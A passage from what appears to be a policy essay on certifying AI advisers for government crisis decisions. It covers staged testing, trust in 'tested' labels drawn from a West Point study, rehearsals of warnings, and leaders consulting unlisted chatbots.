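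The ladder removes much of the delay. One run in each of the 30 families takes 60 working days of officials' time, so three officials could finish in four weeks. If the results are good, the adviser could start criticising plans while officials continue the tests it must pass before making recommendations. The remaining delay would still do harm if the adviser is better than the staff, because the country would lack its best advice in a blockade that started in month three. The secretariat could write an emergency rule that allows the next use up the ladder early in such a case and requires staff to record each time they use the rule.

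A certificate may also lead leaders to trust advice more than the tests justify, and the West Point study offers some support for this worry. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone "extensive testing and training", and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust, but the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. Such a label usually carries some information outside an experiment, so it was sensible for the cadets to respond to it, but they had no way of knowing how informative it was.

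Including the failures and untested conditions in the validity statement should help leaders decide how much weight to give the advice, and the secretariat can test this in a rehearsal. Half the officials would get the full statement, and half would get a note that the adviser "has passed testing". Both groups would then receive the same papers, some of them about crises outside the tested conditions. If the officials with the full statement follow just as much bad advice as the others, the secretariat should restrict the adviser's uses instead of rewriting the warnings.

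Some leaders will prefer an untested adviser to none, which can be reasonable. Suppose the staff make severe errors in 10 per cent of crises, a good adviser would make them in 5 per cent and a bad one in 20 per cent. If *g* is the probability that the adviser is good, following its advice gives an expected error rate of 5*g* + 20(1 − *g*) per cent, which is below 10 only when *g* is more than two thirds. A leader with no test results may well feel that confident after a few impressive answers, but these are poor evidence.

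A ban on unlisted systems would be hard to enforce, since any minister can open a chatbot on a phone, as President Trump reportedly did before the Venezuela operation. Leaders who broke it would also hide the advice from staff who might have caught a mistake. The secretariat could instead ask leaders to pass on any useful advice they get from an unlisted system, and have staff check it before anyone acts on it. Leaders are more likely to cooperate if the tested adviser is as quick and easy to use as the chatbot on their phone.
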